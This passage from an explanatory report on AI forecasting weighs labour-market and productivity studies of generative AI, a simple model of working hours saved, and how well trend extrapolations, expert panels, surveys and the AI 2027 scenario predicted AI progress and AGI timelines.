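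AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is equivalent to 81-fold growth over a year. Todd thought this pace was unlikely to last, partly because there weren't enough chips. The growth is still good evidence that some customers find the models valuable, since customers don't usually triple their spending on something useless.

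AI companies' revenue is weaker evidence of a changed economy. Some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and others are still experimenting. AI is also expensive to provide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even $100 billion a year from American customers would be only about a third of one percent of US output, although the work they get done could be worth several times what they pay.

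### Productivity, pay and the first job

Research on workers measures AI's effects more directly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Different groups got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with similar workers who didn't yet. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained much more, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. But customer support consists of many short, similar conversations, so it is close to an ideal case for such an assistant.

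Gains are smaller when researchers look across whole jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combines surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when few people outside programming had used an agent.

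*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, suggests that effects were still small more recently. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. These are opinions, and executives may not notice a gain of 1 percent, though they would probably notice one of 20 percent.

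The most worrying results concern people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after the researchers adjusted for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than cutting their pay.

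*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found a similar pattern in different data, which covered the careers of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It classed firms as AI adopters if they had advertised jobs for people to introduce AI. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more.

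It is less certain that AI caused the decline, which began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized around it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies were recovering from a pandemic hiring spree. Both would badly hurt junior programmers' job prospects. Adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm removes some of this problem, but it doesn't account for firms that cut junior programmers in particular for other reasons.

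In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14 percent, but this drop was barely statistically significant. Based on these studies, a modest effect on junior hiring is fairly likely, but there is little sign of a general collapse in office employment.

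Predictions that whole occupations would disappear have mostly been wrong so far. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Narayanan says the number of human translators has been roughly stable, even though AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Cheaper scans and translations can increase demand enough to keep people employed. This may not hold for every job, and even when the number of workers is stable, their pay can fall or their work can become duller.

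### Which part of the gain a new model changes

A simple multiplication helps to explain why impressive tools can have small effects on the economy:

share of working hours saved = share of work that AI can help with × share of that work for which people use it × share of time it saves

Suppose AI can help with 40 percent of all work, people use it for a quarter of that work, and it cuts the time those tasks take by 30 percent. The economy then saves 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 3 percent, of its working hours. A new model can change some of these numbers more easily than others.

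| What changes | Work AI can help with | Share for which people use it | Time saved | Working hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 25% | 30% | 3.0% |
| A new model helps with more work | 50% | 25% | 30% | 3.8% |
| A new model saves more time | 40% | 25% | 45% | 4.5% |
| People use the old model more widely | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.0% |
| All of these | 50% | 50% | 45% | 11.3% |

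A model that both helped with more work and saved more time would bring the total gain to 5.6 percent, still less than the economy would gain if people used the old model for twice as much of their work. This example illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and shows why it doesn't depend on AI ability leveling off.

However, the factors can increase together. If a new model becomes reliable enough that people can stop checking its work, it saves them more time and gives them a reason to use it more often. That could move the total most of the way from the first row to the last. The breakout prediction depends on this happening with agents.

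If people save 3 percent of their hours, they can produce in 97 hours what used to take 100, which is about 3.1 percent more output per hour. Spread over five years, that adds 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary upswing. The bottom row would add about 2.4 points a year, more than doubling the usual US growth rate. In both cases, productivity rises only if people put the saved time to use rather than spending it on, for example, longer meetings.

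These gains also happen only once. When everyone who can use AI is using it, output stays higher but its growth returns to the earlier rate, unless newer models keep raising the numbers in the table.

Published estimates use much the same arithmetic. Narayanan's slides cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, the range given in the slides. Acemoglu's low estimate from 2024 assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that firms would find it worth using for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it would cut costs on them by about 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 percent over a decade. Agents now make all three assumptions look low,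 perhaps especially the 23 percent, but the gain would have to be many times larger to count as a transformed economy.

### What the figures can settle so far

The Gallup survey gives a rough upper limit on how many Americans' working lives AI has transformed. About one employee in six uses AI daily, so even if it had transformed working life for all of them, they would be well short of a majority. The figure leaves out people whom AI helps at home and young people who can't find a first job because of it. Both groups would have to be very large to change the conclusion, and nothing in the employment studies suggests that the group of young people is.

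The economic figures are harder to interpret because they roughly fit both the small-steps prediction and a slow version of the breakout prediction. American factories passed 11 percent electrification more than a decade before productivity surged. The share of working hours that involve AI may well be below 11 percent, although a quarter of firms use it. We can therefore infer little about 2035 from weak productivity effects at this stage. They are evidence against the claim that agents have already changed the economy, and they will matter much more if AI's share of working hours passes a third or a half and productivity still hasn't risen.

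Surveys of use help little in judging how AI will affect civilization as a whole. The multiplication above covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out anything AI might discover. A new cancer treatment, for example, would barely change the total hours saved. But discoveries can take years to reach people, and Narayanan points out that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. At that pace, a drug that an AI system designed in December 2026 would reach patients between 2036 and 2041, even if many better models came out in the meantime.

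## What forecasters expected and how well they did

People have been forecasting AI for long enough that many of their earlier claims can now be checked, though claims about 2036 can't be yet. Forecasters mostly extend a trend, ask a panel for estimates, or write a detailed scenario.

### Extending a trend

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. This takes little judgment about AI, so the forecaster's hopes and fears are less likely to distort the result. But the forecaster still has to choose where the trend starts. If METR's trend since 2019 continues for two years, the time horizon will become 13 times as long, compared with nearly 300 times if the faster trend since 2024 continues.

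In early 2025, nobody knew which of the two trends would hold. Todd often forecast progress halfway between them, and progress then followed the faster one. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Todd also admits to misreading percentages. Low on an S-curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. If the ratio of right to wrong answers doubles every period, a score of 2 percent becomes 4 percent after one period and 84 percent after eight. Someone who added two points each period would have expected 18 percent after eight.

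Trends break when the method behind them changes, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Forecasters also can't extrapolate a trend without past results. For example, before 2026 AI had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each, so forecasters had to rely on judgment.

### Asking a panel

Panels work if their members know different things, so that their mistakes partly cancel out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) offers good general evidence for this. It describes an analysis of about a million questions in which events happened roughly as often as crowds had predicted, though the analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Mistakes don't cancel out when everyone errs in the same direction, and most panels have underestimated AI's abilities.

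The clearest case is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects covered and some superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chances they gave to four AI results that had happened by mid-2025:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
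| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so forecasters do not always underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

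The combined forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute started a larger panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent.

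In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered that set of questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Fourteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies, but the panel's question counted substantial help from AI, so the answer is still yes.

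The event happening doesn't make the panel's 60 percent forecast wrong, but it came sooner than the forecast suggested. If the chance had been the same every year until 2040, a 60 percent total would imply only about 7 percent for the first fourteen months, and the experts probably expected most of the chance to come later. Todd had also thought an early date unlikely, putting the chance at 7 percent by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

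The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score is imprecise, but GPT-5.2 still reached it years earlier than the median expert expected.

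Experts' answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, it was 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the researchers may not have thought carefully about the questions, and notes that someone can publish AI papers by specializing in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

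### The 2025 survey

A better result came from a survey that the AI Digest, a website, ran at the start of 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
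|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

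The benchmark forecasts were generally good, with one large miss in cybersecurity. Late respondents had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath while the survey was still open.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. By the end of 2024, the companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

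The respondents made the opposite mistake about public concern. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to be about three times what it was. People who think about AI a lot may overestimate how much others think about it.

### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

A scenario describes events in order, so it can show how one development leads to another. This is useful for a subject like AI-run research, where each step changes the speed of the next. But each added detail makes the story less likely while making it feel more convincing. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 33 percent chance of happening.

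The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group included many figures that it could check later, and it has since graded the scenario several times, first in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

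In February 2026, they estimated that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events that the scenario places a year after its start would take about 18 months. By August, they had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
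| Leading company earns at a yearly rate of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Agents advertised as personal assistants struggle to win users in mid-2025 | Broadly right |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The authors say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure it. The 2025 respondents made the same error.

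The forecasters graded their own predictions. In February, averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead, which gave 65 percent. They chose the method that gave the lower grade, which is reassuring. They also did well against others in the 2025 survey, where Thomas Larsen came 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st among more than 400 respondents, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

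An earlier scenario had a more mixed record. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open, and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade away.

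The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot. It moved them later during 2025. Then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected.

On November 10, the group went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028.

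The new forecast relies heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters can reasonably change their minds when something important happens, but when the dates move this far within a year, someone planning a career or a business should treat any one date as very uncertain.

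### Dates for AGI in late 2026

The expert panel gave much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050. Multiplying each by 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

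Under the panel's definition, the AI must be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do most office jobs but was poor at a few would not count.

These answers are also out of date. The institute collected them between April 20 and May 11, before GPT-6 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

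Leaders at Google DeepMind expect AGI far sooner. Co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, another co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65 percent. Legg uses that term for AI that can do the mental tasks most people can.

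| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

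Much of the spread comes from the definitions. Legg's milestone could arrive decades before the panel's without either forecast being wrong.

Hassabis and Legg both have an interest in saying that AGI is close, because that belief helps their company, which sells AI, attract staff and investment. But that interest alone doesn't explain Legg's forecast. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up with nothing to sell, he already gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

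Company leaders have also forecast better than many people assume. Todd found that they had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters have no products to sell, yet they underestimated AI the most. Todd and the AI Futures Project also have a stake in the question, because both have argued publicly that AGI may come soon.

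The panel's forecasts of AI's impact are more useful than its date for AGI in judging between the small-steps and breakout predictions. The institute asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, the technology of a century, a 24 percent chance that it would matter about as much as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would matter about as much as the rise of humans. Together, that is a 70 percent chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040. AI could become that important even if 2027 feels no different from 2026.

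### Why effects are harder to forecast than scores

Benchmarks are well suited to forecasting because they have clear scores, published histories and companies working to raise those scores. AI's effect on people's lives has none of these, and it also depends on decisions by employers, regulators and families, which benchmark scores don't measure.

Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that agents will be able to handle most household paperwork by the end of 2027. If they can, the chance that most households will hand it over to them by that date might be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. The chance of both is then between 1.8 and 18 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second step, since being certain of the first would only change the range to 2 to 20 percent.

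Forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't show that someone is right about the longer term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Two forecasters can agree on every score for next year and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests leave out most of what matters. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

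Patel says that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect, but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Customers paid almost twice as much as even this optimistic group had forecast, so we can't assume that real-world effects always come later than expected.

Some forecasts of social effects have been accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Forecasts of little change over a short period are the easiest kind to get right.

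The panel's longer forecasts for rapid AI progress include large gains in wealth and health but little change in how people rate their own lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent recently, and American life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100, compared with 79 today. But most groups of forecasters expected people's average rating of their own lives, 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advances.

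AI forecasters may not soon be able to settle whether a more capable model would change how people live, because that is a conditional question, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but it isn't yet clear how well they handle conditional ones.

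### Turning "life-changing" into a forecast

"Next year's models will be life-changing" can't be graded as it stands, because people could argue forever about whether it came true. A forecast needs a date, a measure and a threshold. Here are three questions that would cover much of what people mean by it:

| What the claim might mean | Measure | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over regular chores | Share of US adults in a representative survey who say AI now does a task that used to take them two hours a week or more | Over 50% | December 2027 |
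| The new models are much more valuable than the old ones | Payment that US adults demand, in an experiment with real money, to use only models released before 2027 for a month | Median of at least $200 | December 2027 |
| AI becomes part of most people's working day | Share of US employees who use AI at work daily, according to Gallup | Over 50% | Fourth quarter of 2027 |

The second question is closest to the original claim because it separates the new models from AI in general. It uses the median because an average can be high even when few people benefit. The institute's panel estimated that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026, but some panelists noted that a minority of heavy users largely determines this average.

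Now suppose someone starts with a 50 percent belief that the answer to the Gallup question will be yes. They then learn that 16 percent of employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026. To update the belief, they need two likelihoods. One is the chance of seeing a figure this low if the answer turns out to be yes, and the other is the chance of seeing it if the answer turns out to be no. Bayes' rule then gives:

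new belief = (old belief × likelihood if yes) / (old belief × likelihood if yes + (1 − old belief) × likelihood if no)

For the answer to be yes, daily use would have to more than triple in five quarters. A forecaster who started at 50 percent might therefore put the likelihood of the evidence at 5 percent if the answer is yes and 50 percent if it is no. The updated probability of yes would then be (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 9 percent.

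These likelihoods are judgments, and another person could reasonably choose different ones. Someone who thinks agents could spread through offices as suddenly as ChatGPT spread among the public might put the first likelihood at 20 percent, which gives a new belief of 29 percent. The two people can now see that they disagree about how suddenly workplace habits can change.

By the same method, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only weak evidence on this question, because AI's ability in mathematics is only loosely connected to how often office workers use AI. Someone might have given such a proof a 40 percent chance of appearing by November 2026 if the answer is yes, and 35 percent if it is no. If they had started with a 50 percent probability of yes, the proof would raise it to only 53 percent.
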